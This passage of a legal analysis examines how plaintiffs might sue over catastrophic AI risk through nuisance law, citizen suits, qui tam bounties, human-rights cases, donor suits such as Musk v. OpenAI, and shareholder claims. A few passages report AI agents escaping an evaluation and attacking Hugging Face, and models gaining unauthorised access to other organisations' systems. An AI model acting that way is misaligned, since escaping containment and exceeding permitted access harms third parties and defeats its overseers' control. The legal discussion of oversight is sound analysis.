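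The plaintiffs can reply that the incidents have something in common with the feared disaster. If the plant's owner admitted that nobody knew how to make a valve that held, and that the next plant would be 100 times larger, a judge might well stop the construction. The small leaks would then be evidence about the owner's control of the whole process. The nonprofits make essentially this argument when they say that the companies do not understand their systems and are making them more capable anyway.

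The closest precedent for stopping a danger in advance is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). The Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical waste site built above an old coal mine and made the owner dig up the waste, although state regulators had licensed the site. Experts had testified that the ground could sink and release toxic chemicals or cause an explosion, and the court thought a serious injury highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan, concurring, would have accepted a lower probability for a more severe harm, much as the federal appeals court did in the mad cow case. A California judge could adopt Ryan's view but does not have to. The nonprofits would also need better evidence of probability than they have quoted so far, because the experts in Wilsonville could study the ground beneath the waste.

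### Whether a judge should stop the research

Even if the plaintiffs got past all of this, the judge would still have discretion to refuse the injunction. Lawyers had expressed doubts about this kind of suit two months earlier in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. California courts sometimes decline UCL cases that would require them to set complicated economic policy. In *Desert Healthcare v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court refused to decide whether an insurer had shifted too much financial risk onto a doctors' organisation that later went bankrupt. Freezing frontier AI would be a far larger policy decision. It would also affect people outside the case, including patients waiting for treatments that better models might help find, and would leave foreign developers free to continue.

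The order would be hard to write. A company that violates an injunction can be held in contempt of court, so it has to be able to tell what the injunction forbids. A new model might be better at medicine than its predecessor and worse at hacking, and the order would have to specify whether that model counts as "more capable". The ban on AI-run research has a similar problem. If a model proposes 1,000 experiments and an engineer approves them all in an afternoon, it is unclear whether the model directed the research.

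Money could also be an obstacle. If the plaintiffs want an order before trial, California law generally requires them to post a bond to compensate the defendants if the order turns out to be wrong. A few months' delay could cost each company billions of dollars, and four nonprofits could not guarantee anything close to that. A permanent injunction after trial does not require a bond, but a trial could be years away, and the models in dispute would be obsolete by then.

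The best argument for the order is that a court could undo a freeze, unlike a catastrophe. Users would keep today's models, and the judge could lift the restriction once the companies had shown that they could control more capable ones. The objection that courts should leave the matter to others is also weaker because Congress, according to ABC News, has stopped short of regulating the technology. The judges in *Wilsonville* were willing to close a site even though regulators had approved it.

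A court order might help the companies slow down, which several of their chief executives have supported. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to the rest, and companies that slow down together may be accused of conspiracy, as in the antitrust suit described in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. An injunction would apply to all five companies on the same day without any agreement among them. However, supporting a slower pace does not mean supporting a freeze, and the order would not bind developers outside the case.

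The judge could also grant only part of what the nonprofits want. The evidence about escapes and break-ins might justify requiring secure test environments and outside inspectors, even if the judge makes no finding about human extinction. Florida made a similar request in September 2026, when it asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reported in November that the motion was still pending.

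## Laws that let people sue on the public's behalf

The nonprofits suing in San Francisco must persuade a court that their diverted staff time counts as lost property. A legislature could spare future plaintiffs that argument by adding a clause to a safety law that lets members of the public enforce it. US environmental laws have contained such clauses since 1970, and a federal law against defrauding the government has had one since 1863.

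### Citizen suits

A citizen suit is a lawsuit that a statute lets members of the public bring against someone who breaks it. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a factory needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and the permit sets numerical limits. The factory must measure and report its discharges, and the public can read the reports. If they show more mercury than the permit allows, a resident who uses the river can send notice to the factory, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then wait 60 days. She cannot sue if the government has taken the factory to court and is pursuing the case diligently. Otherwise she can ask a judge to order compliance and impose a penalty for each day of violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury, and she recovers only her legal costs.

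A plaintiff suing over water pollution under this kind of law has to prove little more than that a discharge exceeded the legal limit. She does not have to show that the pollution made anyone sick or that the polluter was careless. A similar law could make a frontier AI developer liable for skipping a safety test, without anyone having to estimate the chance of a disaster.

The main obstacle to these laws is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue over a violation, and a conservation group challenged a government rule that confined part of the Act to projects in the United States or on the high seas. American agencies were helping to pay for projects in Egypt and Sri Lanka that the group believed would harm crocodiles and elephants. Two of its members had visited the areas and hoped to go back, but had made no plans. Justice Antonin Scalia's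 opinion held that hoping to return "some day" did not make their injury imminent, and that a law letting "any person" sue did not remove the need to show an injury.

Scalia's reason was the separation of powers. The Supreme Court had first explicitly linked that principle to standing in 1984, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*. The Constitution requires the president to see that the laws are carried out. Scalia reasoned that if Congress could let every citizen sue over any breach, it could transfer that duty from the president to the courts.

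Within months of the ruling, the law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *What's Standing After Lujan* (1992) that the ban on citizen standing has no basis in the text or history of Article III and is "essentially an invention of federal judges". He also pointed out that, under the opinion, a company that the government regulates will rarely have trouble showing standing, but someone who complains that the government has failed to regulate a company needs "much more". A developer ordered to withdraw a model could therefore easily challenge the order, while residents who wanted such an order might lack standing to seek one.

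Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote separately in *Lujan* that Congress can define new injuries if it identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. *TransUnion* later narrowed this by requiring a new injury to resemble one that courts have traditionally recognised. Congress might still be able to let hospitals and power companies sue a developer that failed to warn them about a serious hacking tool, because they would fear a specific loss. It would be much harder to describe an injury that connects every resident to a developer's skipped biology test.

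The Court was more generous in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). The operator of a waste incinerator had exceeded its limit for discharging mercury into a South Carolina river 489 times. The trial judge found no proof that this had damaged the environment, but people living nearby had stopped swimming and fishing in the river because they feared the mercury. The Court ruled by seven votes to two that this was an injury, because the plaintiffs had to show harm to themselves rather than to the environment, and their fear was reasonable. It also held that penalties paid to the Treasury could help the plaintiffs by deterring further violations.

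In *Clapper* (2013), the Supreme Court limited that reasoning somewhat by refusing to count as an injury money spent out of fear of surveillance that might never happen, whereas the unlawful discharges in *Laidlaw* were certain. An AI case could resemble *Laidlaw* if a developer repeatedly broke a rule about containing its agents and a customer stopped letting its agent handle her email. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic has no particular activity, like swimming in a river, that she could give up to avoid it.

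*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best federal precedent for a danger that everybody shares. Several states wanted the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were already taking its coastal land, and that the number of other people at risk did not matter. The EPA objected that American cars produced only a small part of the world's emissions, but the Court answered that slowing the damage was enough. That answer would help a plaintiff facing the same objection as Tamlyn Hunt in Hawaii, that stopping one developer leaves its rivals' models available.

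But Massachusetts had two advantages besides its shrinking coast. The Court gave it "special solicitude" because it was a state, and the Clean Air Act gave it a right to challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate. No comparable federal statute requires an agency to regulate dangerous AI models.

### Suing for a share of the penalty

Federal law lets some people sue without having been injured. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a private person can sue in the government's name over fraud against it and keep part of the money. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, and the plaintiff a relator. The relator files in secret and gives the evidence to the government, which has 60 days, often extended, to decide whether to take over the case. If a contractor overcharged the government by $10 million, it might owe three times that, or $30 million. A relator who won without the government's help would usually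 receive 25 to 30% of the $30 million, or $7.5 million to $9 million.

The Supreme Court accepted these suits in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). Jonathan Stevens said that his former employer, a state agency, had overstated the hours its staff spent on federally funded work. Any loss was the federal government's, so Stevens had only his possible reward at stake. Scalia, again writing for the Court, thought the reward was not enough to let him sue, because someone who had bet on the outcome would also have money at stake. But he reasoned that the Act had in effect assigned Stevens part of the government's claim, so Stevens could rely on the government's injury, just as a person who buys a debt can sue the debtor without having lent the money. Scalia also noted that English informers had sued under such laws since the 14th century and that the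 first US Congress passed many of them.

Sunstein had already proposed that Congress get around *Lujan* by promising a bounty to citizens who won an environmental case, which would give them a personal stake. After *Vermont Agency*, the statute would have to assign the plaintiff a share of the government's own claim, because a prize for winning would look like Scalia's bet. Suppose a federal AI law set a $1 million penalty for releasing a model without a required test and assigned a quarter of it to whoever sued. A resident whose share of the yearly risk from the invented model is worth $3 would then be suing for $250,000.

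Courts have not settled whether the government can assign a claim when the breach cost it nothing. Scalia described the assigned claim as one for damages, and a skipped test does not take money from the Treasury. But the early informer laws covered offences such as trading with Indian tribes without a licence. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a federal appeals court let a patent lawyer sue a clothing company for marking bow ties with patents that had expired in the 1950s. The court held that breaking the law was itself an injury to the United States, and that Congress had assigned the claim to him. A bounty for skipped tests could rest on the same reasoning.

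A bounty would probably not support an injunction, since plaintiffs need standing for each remedy they seek and the relator owns only a share of the money. The government also keeps control of the claim. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, decided on 13 November 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over the integrity of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had first let the relator run the case, then intervened to end it, partly because the suit conflicted with federal health policy. An administration that wanted faster AI development could likewise ask a court to end a qui tam suit against a developer.

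Qui tam suits still face a constitutional challenge. In *Vermont Agency*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether these suits interfere with the president's powers under Article II. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a Medicare fraud case brought by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor. Epstein Becker Green's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality* quotes the judge's reason: "Zafirov appointed herself. This she may not do." The federal government appealed alongside her, according to the Eleventh Circuit's judgment in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026).

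On 1 September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the qui tam provisions of the False Claims Act (FCA), which let private people, called relators, sue on the government's behalf. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court considered a relator's role too temporary to be a government office, so the president does not have to appoint her. The court did not decide whether relators exercise executive power, though the Florida judge in the case had already said that they do. It sent the case back to that judge to consider two other Article II arguments. Three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the constitutional question, and Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* lists challenges in two more appeals courts. Congress could now pass a law that pays private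 people a bounty for suing over AI harms, but the courts might strike it down.

### Public rights in European environmental law

European environmental law has relied less on bounties and more on giving the public rights to information and a hearing. Smuha, whose account of societal harm appears at the start, suggests borrowing three of its mechanisms for AI. The first is public oversight, including an impact assessment that outsiders can comment on. For example, an authority that wanted software to detect welfare fraud would have to publish an assessment of the software's likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before designing or buying it. The second is an agency that monitors AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency monitors the environment. The third is a set of rights that people can use without showing that they were harmed.

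Those rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty to which the EU and most European countries belong. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The public can comment on decisions such as a permit for a power station, and the authority has to take the comments into account. People can also go to court if an authority ignores these rights or breaks environmental law. Smuha describes this last right as open to all members of society, but the treaty lets countries set conditions on who may sue. Environmental organisations have the broadest right to sue under the treaty. In the *Trianel* case (2011), one such group challenged a coal plant in Germany under rules that protected nature and not individuals. The CJEU held that Germany could not block the challenge for that reason.

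The German group could sue because the plant needed official approval. A company that releases a frontier model in the EU does not need a permit, so there is usually no public decision to challenge. The rights Smuha proposes would therefore work best against governments that use AI, though she also suggests considering them for private systems that shape public life, such as social media platforms. They would apply to frontier models only if a law required an authority to approve each release or let the public challenge the developer's decision.

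Smuha criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for not even letting citizens complain to a regulator. Article 85 of the final Act partly fixes this. But Article 89 gives the right to complain about breaches of the rules on general-purpose models only to companies that build products on those models. A resident who fears that a model could contribute to a pandemic can write to the European Commission, but the Act gives her no right to make the Commission respond.

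### Climate and pollution as human rights cases

Human rights law offers another way to bring a shared danger before a judge. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 states, and it normally requires applicants to be victims of a violation. People cannot complain about a law or policy simply as concerned citizens. In two recent cases about threats to large populations, the court dealt with this requirement in opposite ways.

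| | *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024) | *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Heatwaves made worse by climate change | Illegal dumping and burning of waste around Naples, in an area with 2.9 million residents |
| Individual applicants | No standing | Standing if they lived in officially listed municipalities |
| Associations | Standing | No standing |
| Right violated | Private and family life (Article 8) | Life (Article 2) |
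| Result | Switzerland had to choose adequate climate measures | Italy had two years to produce a clean-up strategy, independent monitoring and public information |

Four women and an association of more than 2,000 older women brought the Swiss case. Everyone is exposed to climate change, so the judges set a very high threshold for individuals, who had to show intense exposure and a pressing need for personal protection. Older women die in heatwaves more often than most people, but these four had not shown that ordinary precautions would fail to protect them. The association could sue because it was lawfully established, existed to defend people against climate threats and could genuinely represent them. It did not have to prove that any of its members would have qualified as a victim.

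In Italy the pollution affected a defined area of 90 municipalities that officials had listed, and the court accepted that their residents faced a serious, genuine and ascertainable risk to life. They did not need to show that the waste had caused a particular illness. Scientific uncertainty about the pollution's exact effects did not excuse the authorities, who had known about the dumping for years. Because so many individual victims could sue, the judges saw no reason to extend the Swiss rule to associations.

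Catastrophic AI risk would fit the Swiss pattern better, because no list of municipalities identifies who is at risk. An association might argue that its state had failed to regulate frontier AI, much as the Swiss women did about emissions. The court already expects states to control dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), it held Turkey responsible for a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish dump, because an expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier. That precedent covers sudden disasters, which AI might cause, but the judgment came 11 years after the deaths.

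The analogy with climate change fails because there is no comparable evidence for an AI catastrophe. Scientists can measure how much the world has warmed, estimate how many people die from heat, and calculate roughly how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before it reaches a given temperature. The court could therefore criticise Switzerland for not setting a carbon budget. Nobody can estimate expected deaths from a model's abilities in this way, and nobody has died in an AI catastrophe. Smuha recognises a similar problem with harms to democracy, which are harder to measure than an oil spill.

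The court also based the Swiss association's standing on special features of climate change, so it could refuse to apply the rule to AI. It usually leaves states a wide choice of methods, so an EU country could point to the AI Act as proof that it had acted, and an association suing over AI would have to show that the Act was inadequate. Even if the association won, the state would only have to do more, because the court cannot give orders to a company.

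### People not yet born

Some of the people with the most to lose from a catastrophe have not been born yet. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of children asked the Philippine government to cancel all its logging licences. They said the country had only about 1.2 million hectares of rainforest left and was losing 200,000 a year. The Supreme Court held that they could sue on behalf of themselves and future generations, because each generation has a duty to preserve a healthy environment for the next.

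*Oposa* changed less than its famous language about future generations suggests. The law professor Dante Gatmaytan pointed out that the children would have had standing without that language, because they already had a constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court sent the case back for trial, but the plaintiffs did not pursue it, so no judge cancelled the licences.

A legislature could instead appoint someone to speak for future people. Judges in inheritance cases already appoint guardians to protect the shares of heirs who may be born later. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot overrule their decisions. Such offices are easy to abolish because the people they serve cannot vote. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations for about five years and did not appoint another.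 A guardian for AI risks would need a secure budget, the power to sue, and a legal duty it could enforce against others.

It is also unclear whom such a guardian would be protecting. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained this puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, so after a century or two almost no one alive would have existed under a different policy. Suppose a government allows a risky AI system in 2027 and a woman born in 2150 suffers from the results. If the government had refused, she would probably never have been born. Unless her life is not worth living, she can't easily say that the decision made her worse off.

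Courts have faced a small version of this puzzle. In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), a hearing specialist wrongly reported that a girl's hearing was normal. She was deaf from a hereditary condition, and her parents then had a second deaf child. The second girl sued, although her parents would not have conceived her if the specialist had diagnosed her sister correctly. The California Supreme Court refused general damages because it could not compare her life with never existing, but it let her recover the extra costs of her deafness. Some philosophers respond to Parfit in a similar way, arguing that an act can harm someone by leaving her below a decent standard of living, or violate her rights, even if she would not otherwise have existed.

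These answers do not cover extinction. If an AI disaster killed everyone, no later generation would exist to fall below any standard. A guardian who sued to prevent the disaster would represent people who would exist only if she won. She could still argue that extinction would be a terrible loss and would wrong everyone alive at the time. But then she would be defending a public interest or the rights of living people, and a citizen suit could do that without a guardian for the unborn.

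### A citizen-suit clause for frontier AI

A state could add such a suit to a frontier safety law like California's SB 53, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The following clause is an invented example:

- **Breach.** A frontier developer may not offer a model without completing and recording every test that this law or the developer's published safety plan requires, or without the safeguards that the plan promises. Each day of non-compliance is a separate violation.
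- **Plaintiff.** Any resident of the state may sue, and so may any nonprofit that has worked on public safety or consumer protection for at least two years.
- **Notice.** The plaintiff must give the attorney general and the developer 60 days' notice, with the evidence and a signed opinion from a qualified expert. If lives are in immediate danger, five days are enough.
- **Attorney general.** Nobody may file a citizen suit while the attorney general is diligently pursuing the same breach in court. The attorney general may join a citizen suit at any time.
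- **Remedy.** The court may order the developer to complete the test or restore the safeguard, and may suspend the model until it does. It may impose a daily penalty, payable to the state. A successful plaintiff recovers reasonable legal costs but no damages or bounty.

Suppose the developer of the model that could help make a pathogen promised that biologists would test it, but released it with half the tests undone. The resident who had no rights under the GDPR could now send a notice. If the developer did nothing for 60 days, she could ask a judge to order the remaining tests and suspend the model in the meantime. She would not have to prove that a disaster was likely, or that her risk differed from her neighbours'.

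The rule about daily violations responds to two Supreme Court cases. *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) held that citizens cannot sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are entirely in the past. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a company filed years of overdue reports on its toxic chemicals after receiving notice. The Court dismissed the suit because no remedy would have helped the plaintiffs. A developer could similarly argue that it broke the law only on the day it released the model. Under the invented clause, the breach continues until the tests are finished.

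A resident would do better to use this clause in state court, because a federal judge would probably find that the resident had no injury. State courts differ on whether they require one. Michigan has let any person sue to protect its natural resources since 1970. Its supreme court adopted the *Lujan* test in the early 2000s, then abandoned it in 2010. In Texas, a 2021 law offered at least $10,000 to anyone who successfully sued over certain abortions, but a state judge dismissed one such suit in 2022 because the plaintiff had no connection to the abortion.

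The clause enforces only the duties in the law and in the developer's own plan, so it does nothing about a model that passes every required test and still carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk. Developers might also promise less in their plans, so the law itself should require the most important tests. Before anyone can sue, someone has to find out about the breach. Factories publish their discharges, but an outsider cannot see which tests a developer skipped unless the law requires a public record of testing.

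### Would the clause lead to abusive suits?

Opponents say that private enforcement attracts lawyers looking for money. Goldberg and Hansen make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Both practise at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. They want only governments to enforce AI regulations, and private suits limited to people who have suffered an injury.

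Much of their evidence comes from laws that pay plaintiffs a fixed sum for each violation. A federal law allows up to $1,500 for an unwanted call or text message, and plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. An Illinois law on biometric data allowed $1,000 for each careless violation. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs did not need to show any harm beyond the violation. The number of cases rose from nine in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after it. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees, or about $1.8 million per employee.

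Multiplying a fixed sum by a large number of people or scans can produce excessive damages like these. White Castle eventually settled for $9.4 million, and in 2024 Illinois limited each person to one award. An AI law with the same design could produce far larger awards. At $1,000 per user, a company that missed a test on a chatbot with 100 million users would owe $100 billion, whether or not the missed test mattered. The invented clause avoids this by counting days instead of users and sending the penalties to the state.

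Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study of the Illinois cases in which plaintiffs received an average of $506 and their lawyers $11.5 million. This compares one person's share with the lawyers' total. In a class of 45,000 people, payments of $506 would come to about $23 million, so fees of $11.5 million would be about a third of the settlement, which is a large share but an ordinary one for lawyers paid only if they win. The law has also changed what companies do. Clearview AI, which had built a face recognition database from photos on the internet, agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop selling access to most private companies in the United States.

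A more serious objection is that suing well requires judgement. Regulators can investigate first, distinguish a careless company from a dishonest one, and let it correct a mistake. Goldberg and Hansen report that California's attorney general brought companies into compliance in 75% of the privacy cases in which it sent notices. The 60-day notice would preserve some of these advantages, since a developer could avoid a suit by finishing its tests. But it would also give developers a reason to delay testing until somebody noticed the tests were missing. A legislature could discourage that by letting the attorney general collect penalties for the days before the developer complied.

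Even without a bounty, lawyers would still have an incentive to sue for the fees. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on toxic chemicals, lets anyone acting in the public interest sue a business that fails to warn people about them, after giving the attorney general 60 days' notice. Private plaintiffs send thousands of notices a year, and much of the settlement money goes to their lawyers. Some manufacturers have removed lead from their products to avoid a suit, but many businesses post warnings that few people read. Frontier developers might similarly write long test reports mainly to satisfy a judge. But there are only a few such developers, so a lawyer could not send the same letter to thousands of small businesses that can't afford to fight a lawsuit.

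Goldberg and Hansen are right that existing law already gives many injured people a way to sue, but the clause is for people who have not been injured. Their alternative would leave those people with very little recourse, because it would allow penalties only if someone had used AI maliciously and caused "specific, identifiable harm". Under that standard, even the attorney general could not fine the developer that released its model with half the biology tests undone, because nobody would have been harmed yet.

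The case for letting citizens sue is therefore strongest when the government has the power to act and does not use it, as happened with New York City's hiring law. A state that trusted its attorney general to have the staff and independence to take on the largest AI companies would gain less from letting citizens sue.

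## Donors, shareholders and employees as plaintiffs

A citizen-suit clause would give a claim to people who have none, while some of a frontier developer's donors, shareholders and employees already have one because the law protects their gift, investment or job. They don't have to be likely victims of a catastrophe. But a court normally orders a remedy for the interest behind the claim, so these plaintiffs can win without making anyone else safer.

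### Who enforces a charity's purpose

An heir can sue a trustee who spends the inheritance on himself, but when a charity for curing blindness wastes its money, no blind person can show that the money was hers. Courts therefore let the attorney general sue on the public's behalf. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity". If OpenAI departs from its charitable purpose, the attorney general can therefore sue on behalf of everyone whom a catastrophe would kill, without proving that one is likely.

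Until *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964), only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In that case, the state's supreme court also allowed people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees, to sue, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. The court still wanted to protect charities from lawsuits by the general public.

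### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and the rent on its offices until September 2020. These figures come from the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property there. Musk sued in August 2024, when he owned a competitor, xAI. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source.

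Musk also asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue in the government's name. The attorney general refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), so Musk had to rely on his own position as a donor.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already declined to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up". But she accepted that using the public's money to convert a nonprofit causes "significant and irreparable harm", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025). The federal judge in Hawaii made no such concession to Tamlyn Hunt, who sued over the dangers of AI itself. Musk alleged the loss of a charity, so he did not need to predict a disaster.

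OpenAI argued that a donor has no standing to enforce a gift once he has made it. The Second Restatement of Trusts, an influential 1959 summary of American trust law, took that position, but its successor lists the donor among those who may sue. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that California follows the newer version. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had paid through donor-advised funds, which legally own what donors put into them and need not follow the donors' advice. She replied that the funds had supported OpenAI as Musk advised. She thought a stricter rule would leave many charitable trusts without enforcement.

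After three weeks of evidence, the jury in Oakland reached a verdict in less than two hours. It answered only the first question on the form, whether Musk had sued within the three years allowed (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). OpenAI argued that this period had run out because it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until 2023, when an investment by Microsoft removed the limits on investors' profits. The jury sided with OpenAI. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims (Ortutay, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*, 2026).

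Nobody therefore decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had betrayed it. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) say the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Gradual change makes enforcement harder still, because a donor may be unable to prove a breach at the first small step and may be too late to sue once the breach is obvious.

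Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). The trial judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, because Musk's deadline to sue depended on the facts and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The press does not appear to have reported a decision.

A donor's claim enforces the terms of the gift, which may not reduce the danger from AI, and it is unclear whether a victory for Musk would have made AI safer. He wanted up to $150 billion for charity, Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to the for-profit structure. A stronger nonprofit might have found it easier to hold back a dangerous model. But Musk's other condition, that OpenAI's technology be open source, could have had the opposite effect. If a developer publishes the weights of a model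 that can help make a pathogen, anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Donors also have nothing to enforce against most frontier developers. Of the five companies that the four nonprofits sued in November 2026, only OpenAI began as a charity.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained more from OpenAI than Musk did, and without a trial. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

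Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

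The safety filter from the discussion of damages would save the public more than it cost, but a developer with $1 trillion in assets would lose money by buying it. If the rule on directors required them to ignore the shareholders, they would have good reason to buy the filter, no matter how little the company could pay after a disaster.

However, the rule restricts only what directors may consider. Directors who sincerely believed that humanity would gain from a risky release could still approve it. If the attorney general suspected that profit was the real motive, he or she would probably need internal records to prove it. A worried resident could not bring the case, because the memorandum is an agreement between OpenAI and the attorney general.

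The coalition Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The table draws on the coalition's later review of OpenAI's compliance (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

| Undertaking | What the public knew in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | OpenAI had not said publicly which decisions this covers |
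| The safety committee can halt a release | Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice |
| A second director, besides Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026 | OpenAI had not named one |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | The first report was due soon |

The information about delays came from Kolter's testimony in Musk's case, so a suit that failed still told the public something about safety.

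These arrangements faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The public does not know whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The attorney general can ask about this at the quarterly meetings the memorandum provides for.

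### Misleading statements to investors

Shareholders have a different advantage over the general public, since any court will recognise a fall in share price as an injury. US securities law lets investors sue if they lose money because a company misled them about something important. A risk warning can be misleading if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), Google's parent company had told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it knew that a software fault had exposed users' private data. A federal appeals court let the investors' case proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

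Anthropic filed publicly in October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market. If a document registering shares for sale contains an important falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. The filing's warning about uninsurable harm would make it hard for investors to claim later that Anthropic had hidden the danger, though the nonprofits in San Francisco quote the same warning against the company.

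According to Not For Private Gain, Anthropic's models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If a company in that position told investors only that such access might occur, they could object, as Alphabet's shareholders did, that the company had described something that had already happened as a mere possibility.

Investors who win get money, and the company can avoid the next suit by publishing a better warning instead of building a safer model. Their losses are also a poor measure of the danger. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion concealed the invented model's 1 in 10,000 yearly risk. Since shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, their expected loss is

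1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year,

or 0.01% of the company's value. The public's expected loss is ten times as large. News of the risk might not move the share price noticeably, and investors would then have no loss to sue over.

### Directors who fail to oversee a danger

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company. This is usually a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues in the company's name and any damages go to the company. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* (1996), directors are liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they consciously ignore problems reported through it.

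After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue because the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety (*Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Shareholders brought a similar suit after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. It settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with relevant safety experience and create an ombudsman for employees' concerns.

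Those last two terms addressed the danger itself, but only after people had died. Shareholders could sue an AI developer's directors before anyone dies, because the suit would be based on harm to the company. Legal bills and lost customers after a break-in might be enough. But the shareholders would have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith, and carelessness among engineers does not prove that.

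Delaware judges also distinguish between ignoring the law and misjudging a business risk. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), the court dismissed most of a suit against bank directors who had allegedly ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. A director who misjudged the chance of an AI disaster might have the same defence. The defence would be weaker if the company had broken its published safety plan, because SB 53 makes that illegal.

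Shareholders cannot use this kind of suit to protect their other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the damage it did to the wider economy, because most of its investors also held shares in other companies. A Delaware court dismissed the case because directors of an ordinary company must serve its shareholders as owners of that company, even if its profits cost them more elsewhere.

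### Enforcing a public benefit

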